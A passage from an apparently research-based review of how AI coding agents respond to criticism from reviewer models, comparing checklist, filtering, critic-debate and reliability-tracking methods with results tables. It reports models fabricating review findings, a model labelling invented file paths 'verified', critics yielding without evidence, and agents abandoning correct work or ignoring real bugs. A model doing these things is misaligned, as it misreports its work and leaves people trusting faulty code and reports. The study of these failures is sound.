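```

When the reply arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and leaves the rest of the work alone. What it does next depends on its confidence and on how specific the criticism is:

| Confidence in the claim | Vague criticism | Specific criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if the check confirms it |
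| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before editing | Fix that part and keep the rest |

Bui tested the method on five Gemini models, mostly with simulated users, and counted two kinds of error: false reversals, where the agent breaks or disowns correct work because of mistaken criticism, and missed corrections, where it leaves a fault in place despite valid criticism.

In the simplest test, the agent judged whether a finished patch met each requirement, received a complaint that named no failing case, and judged again. Without the checklist, the complaint lowered its confidence about equally whether the patch was right or wrong, and the agent reversed 744 of 6,074 correct judgements (12.2%). With the checklist, it reversed one of 6,130. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the method includes an instruction to keep well-supported work when criticism is vague, and a reviewer model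 usually names a fault.

A test on 20 reports and calculations is more informative about timing. Each of the five models received mistaken criticism of 15 correct drafts and valid criticism of five flawed ones:

| Method | Correct drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed | Passing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58 of 100 |
| Checklist written after the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65 of 100 |
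| Checklist written before, without confidence figures | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 66 of 100 |
| Full method | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89 of 100 |

The same checklist with the same instructions helped far less when the agent wrote it after reading the criticism. This supports Bui's explanation that criticism biases the agent's view of its earlier checks.

But a separate run on the same 20 scenarios suggests that an agent can get most of the benefit without a checklist. Without help, agents spoiled 35 of the 75 correct drafts. They spoiled four when the prompt told them to stand firm unless the criticism contained new evidence, and none with the full method. The instruction alone left 92 of 100 drafts passing, compared with 94 for the full method. The prompt that made agents most stubborn left 97 passing, but this test favors agents that ignore criticism, because three of every four complaints were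 mistaken.

One test used 476 difficult exam questions with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints. Each model's score was the average of the share of mistaken hints it resisted and the share of valid hints it accepted. Across the four models tested, scores rose from 57–72% to 63–79% with the full method. The plain instruction to stand firm scored within 3 points of the full method on every model.

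### The corrections that agents missed

The test closest to a code review used 110 programming tasks. The agent submitted a patch and then received a complaint about one requirement, and a hidden test determined whether the complaint was valid. Adding up Bui's figures for four models gives:

| | No checklist | Instruction to stand firm | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches passing before the complaint | 48 of 326 | 59 of 330 | 54 of 331 |
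| Patches passing after the agent's response | 64 of 326 | 82 of 330 | 78 of 331 |
| Code left unchanged after a valid complaint | 25 of 98 | 31 of 107 | 42 of 95 |
| False reversals after mistaken complaints, by model | 9–21% | 0–10% | 0–9% |

On finished code, the full checklist method had no clear advantage over a one-sentence instruction in the prompt. Both protected correct work, and the number of passing patches rose by about the same amount with each. But agents using the full method ignored 44% of the valid complaints, compared with 29% for agents given only the instruction and 26% for agents given neither.

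The checklist did more harm when criticism arrived while the agent was still working. In coding sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, agents that wrote a checklist before every reply fixed 18 of 46 real faults and finished 22 of 80 tasks, while agents without one fixed 25 of 45 faults and finished 35 tasks. Bui also tried a selective version, in which the agent writes the checklist only when its confidence in the whole piece of work is below 0.9. Those agents fixed 18 of 39 faults and finished 29 tasks. According to the abstract, this version fixed more real bugs than the baseline. That was true of Gemini 3.8 Flash (17 of 23 compared with 12 of 23) but not of the four models together.

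An agent can also defend a wrong first answer more easily once it has written it down. In a financial analysis test where most replies contained helpful corrections, the full method cut one model's pass rate from 74% to 42% and the smallest model's from 66% to 20%. Only the strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, was almost unaffected. Bui concludes that confidence is a useful guide when it reflects a completed check rather than a guess.

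Unverified claims can also get into the record itself. In one session, an agent had met all six goals and correctly kept its work after a vague complaint. But its next checklist listed the program as needing revision, with the complaint as evidence. After another complaint, the agent rewrote the program, and the new version met only one of the six goals. A review tool could cause the same problem if the agent copied "the total overflows" from a review into its notes as fact.

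Writing the checklist before every reply added about 17,500 tokens per coding session, while the selective version added about 2,700. After correction for multiple comparisons, 25 of the study's 85 main results remained significant, including those for patch review and the first test on reports. All the models came from one company. The criticism came from simulated users, so agents might respond differently to a reviewer they had called themselves.

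Because the agent decides when to request a review, the request is a convenient time to record its checks. An application could require the agent to list its completed checks before it can call `review_code`. On this evidence, the list should contain only what the agent has tested.

### A second pass that tries to refute each finding

A server can also remove false findings before the agent reads them. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a system that does this, with code on Alibaba's GitHub page. First, a separate agent reviews each changed file and can search the rest of the project. The same model then filters the findings, seeing only them and the diff. It tries to refute each finding and deletes those that the diff contradicts, but it can't add or rewrite any. It keeps any finding that depends on code outside the diff, since the reviewer may have seen that code. If the filter's answer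 is unreadable, the system keeps all the findings.

This caution limits which false claims the filter can delete. In the invented review of the `sum_to` file, the code that disproves the claims about a missing check and threading might be outside the diff. If so, the filter would have to keep both. It could delete the overflow claim only by combining the diff with knowledge of how Python handles integers.

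The evaluation used 200 real pull requests with 1,505 known issues that engineers had verified. A language model judged whether each finding matched a known issue. These are the results for three of the six models:

| Model | System | Findings | Matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 889 | 301 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 5,980 | 435 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
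| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 465 | 176 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 1,200 | 191 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 728 | 234 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 266 | 74 | 27.8% | 4.9% |

Across all six models, OpenCodeReview had a precision of 25.2% to 37.8% and a recall of 11.7% to 20.0%. Even after filtering, most findings matched no known issue, so an agent would still need to check them.

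*OpenCodeReview* credits the filter for the higher precision but reports no run without it. The system also differs from Claude Code in how it chooses files, what it tells the reviewer to look for and which tools the reviewer has. Any of these could explain the gain. Counting the false alarms and real issues before and after the filter ran would have shown how many of each it removed.

That second number is important because a filter can discard true findings. *OpenCodeReview* describes its filter as preserving recall, but its system had lower recall than Claude Code with all five models that both used. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code matched 134 more known issues, but it also produced 4,957 more findings that matched none, about 37 for each additional issue. Some of those findings may have been real problems missing from the list. The comparison is also between whole systems, so it can't show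 what the filter discarded.

Whether 37 extra findings are worth one more real issue depends on how much effort it takes to check them. They could be worthwhile for payment code if a program can test each claim in seconds, but might not be if an agent edits the code after every finding. A server can also make filtering less risky by keeping rejected findings in a separate list, with the reason for each rejection, so that a person or a test could recover a real defect.

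### A critic that audits the reviewer

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had the reviewer defend its findings. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer examines it, and a critic checks the review for false findings and missed bugs. The reviewer and the critic exchange messages until they agree or reach five rounds. Only the main agent edits the code, and only after this exchange ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role, so the experiment tests the arrangement rather than the effect of using a different model.

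The main agent passed 77% of 105 programming problems both alone and with one reviewer, and 87% with a reviewer and a critic. A rival system with five agents scored 82% in the paper's table but 85% in its text, so the lead may be as small as two points.

The method did worse when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews directly. They compared the findings on 100 pull requests with human reviewers' comments. The reviewer and critic together scored an F1 of 0.457, below a single reviewer's 0.495.

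Qiu and Gill call the problem false consensus, meaning that the models agree without enough evidence. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added another speculative one, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. An agent that received only that review would see that the two models agreed, but would not know that the critic had found a real bug.

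They then changed the prompts so that the critic had to choose one of three verdicts:

- It agrees, and the reviewer keeps its findings.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer revises that finding.
- It has a concern but no code to cite, and the reviewer must find code that either confirms the finding or refutes it.

F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods Qiu and Gill compared. The change took little effort and is plausible, but they designed it after studying failures on the same benchmark and report no test of it on new pull requests. They also give no significance test, and their measure counts a valid finding as wrong if the human reviewers didn't mention it.

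The overflow claim about `sum_to` also shows a gap in the rules. No line of the function confirms or refutes the claim, because the answer depends on how Python stores integers. Running the function once would settle it, but the reviewer and critic could quote code to each other for five rounds without doing so.

On 500 real software issues, the full procedure raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2% (18 more issues) but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Qiu and Gill did not give the lone agent the same budget for retries. In one failure, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic did not reject the question as out of scope, and the main agent added code for that case and failed the hidden tests. The agent therefore needs to know whether a concern is part of its task, as well as have evidence that the concern is real.

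### Weighing a reviewer by its record

An agent that can't judge a claim directly might still have a record of how often its source has been right. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates judging the sources from answering the question. The model first sees only how other models, its peers, answered earlier questions, and writes a profile of their reliability. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and the profile.

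The separation addresses a weakness that Zhou and colleagues found in small models that saw everything at once. When the researchers made the previously reliable peer wrong and the unreliable one right, the models' accuracy changed little, so they had mostly ignored the history. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell by 30 to 68 percentage points, so the models were still following the peers.

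In the hardest version, one peer was always right and three gave plausible answers with deliberate errors. On 90 general knowledge questions, with the peers' reasoning included, the two-step method raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 88% to 99%. A small Qwen model, which the experimenters had also trained to identify the reliable peer, improved from 79% to 90%. When all the peers were trying to answer correctly, strong models gained little.

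A peer that is always right is unusually easy to trust, since a model can score 100% by copying it. When that peer started giving wrong answers, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues warn that models may rely too heavily on a peer that later fails or that an attacker takes over.

Real reviewers are much less consistent than these peers. The reviewer of `sum_to` was right about the loop and wrong about the overflow in the same paragraph, and the agent could not have used an overall track record to tell which finding was correct. A track record is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to check a reviewer's findings. It also has to be specific to one model and version, because some review tools switch to another model when the usual one is unavailable.

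### The same false finding as prose and as a record

The overflow claim shows what a more careful format could add. With verbatim relay, the agent receives a confident sentence:

```text
The total will overflow for large n, so reject any n above 65535.
```

A server could instead return this record:

```json
{
  "claim": "The total overflows when n is above 65535.",
  "location": "sums.py, line 4",
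  "evidence": "Inferred from reading the code. Nobody ran it.",
  "test": "Fix the loop, then call sum_to(65536). Correct: 2147516416. 32-bit overflow: -2147450880.",
  "reviewer": "A language model (name and version)",
  "reviewer_saw": "The function and a one-line specification."
}
```

The finding is just as false, but each field gives the agent something to work with:

| Field | What the agent can do with it |
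|---|---|
| Claim | Accept or reject it without affecting the finding about the loop |
| Location | Open the file and see that the code is Python |
| Evidence | See that the claim is an inference and not an observation |
| Test | Run it and compare the answer with both predictions |
| Reviewer | Treat the claim as a model's opinion and look up that model's record |
| What the reviewer saw | Judge whether missing context could explain a mistake |

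The test returns 2147516416, which is correct, so the agent can drop the overflow finding. The instruction to fix the loop first matters because the original function returns 2147450880, and an agent could mistake that wrong answer for proof of an overflow.

The agent could also have run the function after reading the prose, since it already had the code. The record only makes the check more obvious and less work. This example illustrates a design but doesn't show how the design affects agents.

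Evidence for the individual fields is uneven. In Cuadron and Gupta's repair experiments, naming the failing tests helped agents considerably, which supports including the test field. Bronder's "unchecked" wrapper did not reduce the number of wrong codes the model adopted, so a warning label alone may do little. However, the model used a checking tool every time it had one. Yang and colleagues found that making an agent acknowledge a critique lowered uptake, so a required field for the agent's reply could become a formality too.

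A reviewer can also fill in a field falsely, as when Gemini labelled invented file paths "verified" in Stone's records. The server already has the model's name and the material it sent, so it should fill in those two fields itself. It could also run the test and attach the output, so that part of the review would rest on a measurement instead of the reviewer's opinion.

### Common advice on rounds, editing and escalation

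Much of the practical advice about review loops has not been tested directly. *Cross-Model Adversarial Review* (2026) recommends using a different model as the critic, letting only the builder fix the code, starting a new critic session each round, and having a person take over after three failures. For debates between models, it recommends stopping after three rounds without progress or five rounds of continued disagreement.

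A limit on rounds is sensible because false alarms accumulate and Cuadron and Gupta's failure messages helped less and less as they were repeated. But no experiment here compares a limit of three rounds with two or five for written reviews. Anthropic's team also uses three, which shows that three is workable but doesn't establish that it is best.

Song found that a second review in the same conversation did worse than a fresh one, which gives some support to starting a new critic each time. But a new critic doesn't know which claims the agent has already disproved, so it could report the same false overflow in every round until it reaches the limit. The agent can avoid this by sending a list of dismissed claims with the test result for each. Without the results, the list could lead the critic to overlook a real fault.

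Letting only the builder edit makes it clear which model is responsible for the code. It also lets the builder refuse a bad change, which Claude could not do when Codex rewrote its programs in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. Qiu and Gill also let only the main agent edit, but they did not test letting the reviewer edit.

Advice about how critical a reviewer should be often assumes that a person will read the result. UW-Madison DSI's *Guide* suggests a prompt that favours false positives over missed problems, and leaves the human reviewer to evaluate each finding. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review* warns that a model told to find problems will find them even where none exist, and also relies on a person to dismiss the false ones. Copying such a prompt into an automatic loop removes the human check that made it reasonable, so the agent gets all the extra false alarms and may act on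 them.

People with enough experience and time can do this filtering, as OpenAI's contractors did with CriticGPT's comments. A person who receives an escalation after three failed rounds also needs to see the code, the disputed claim and the test results, not just a message that two models disagree.
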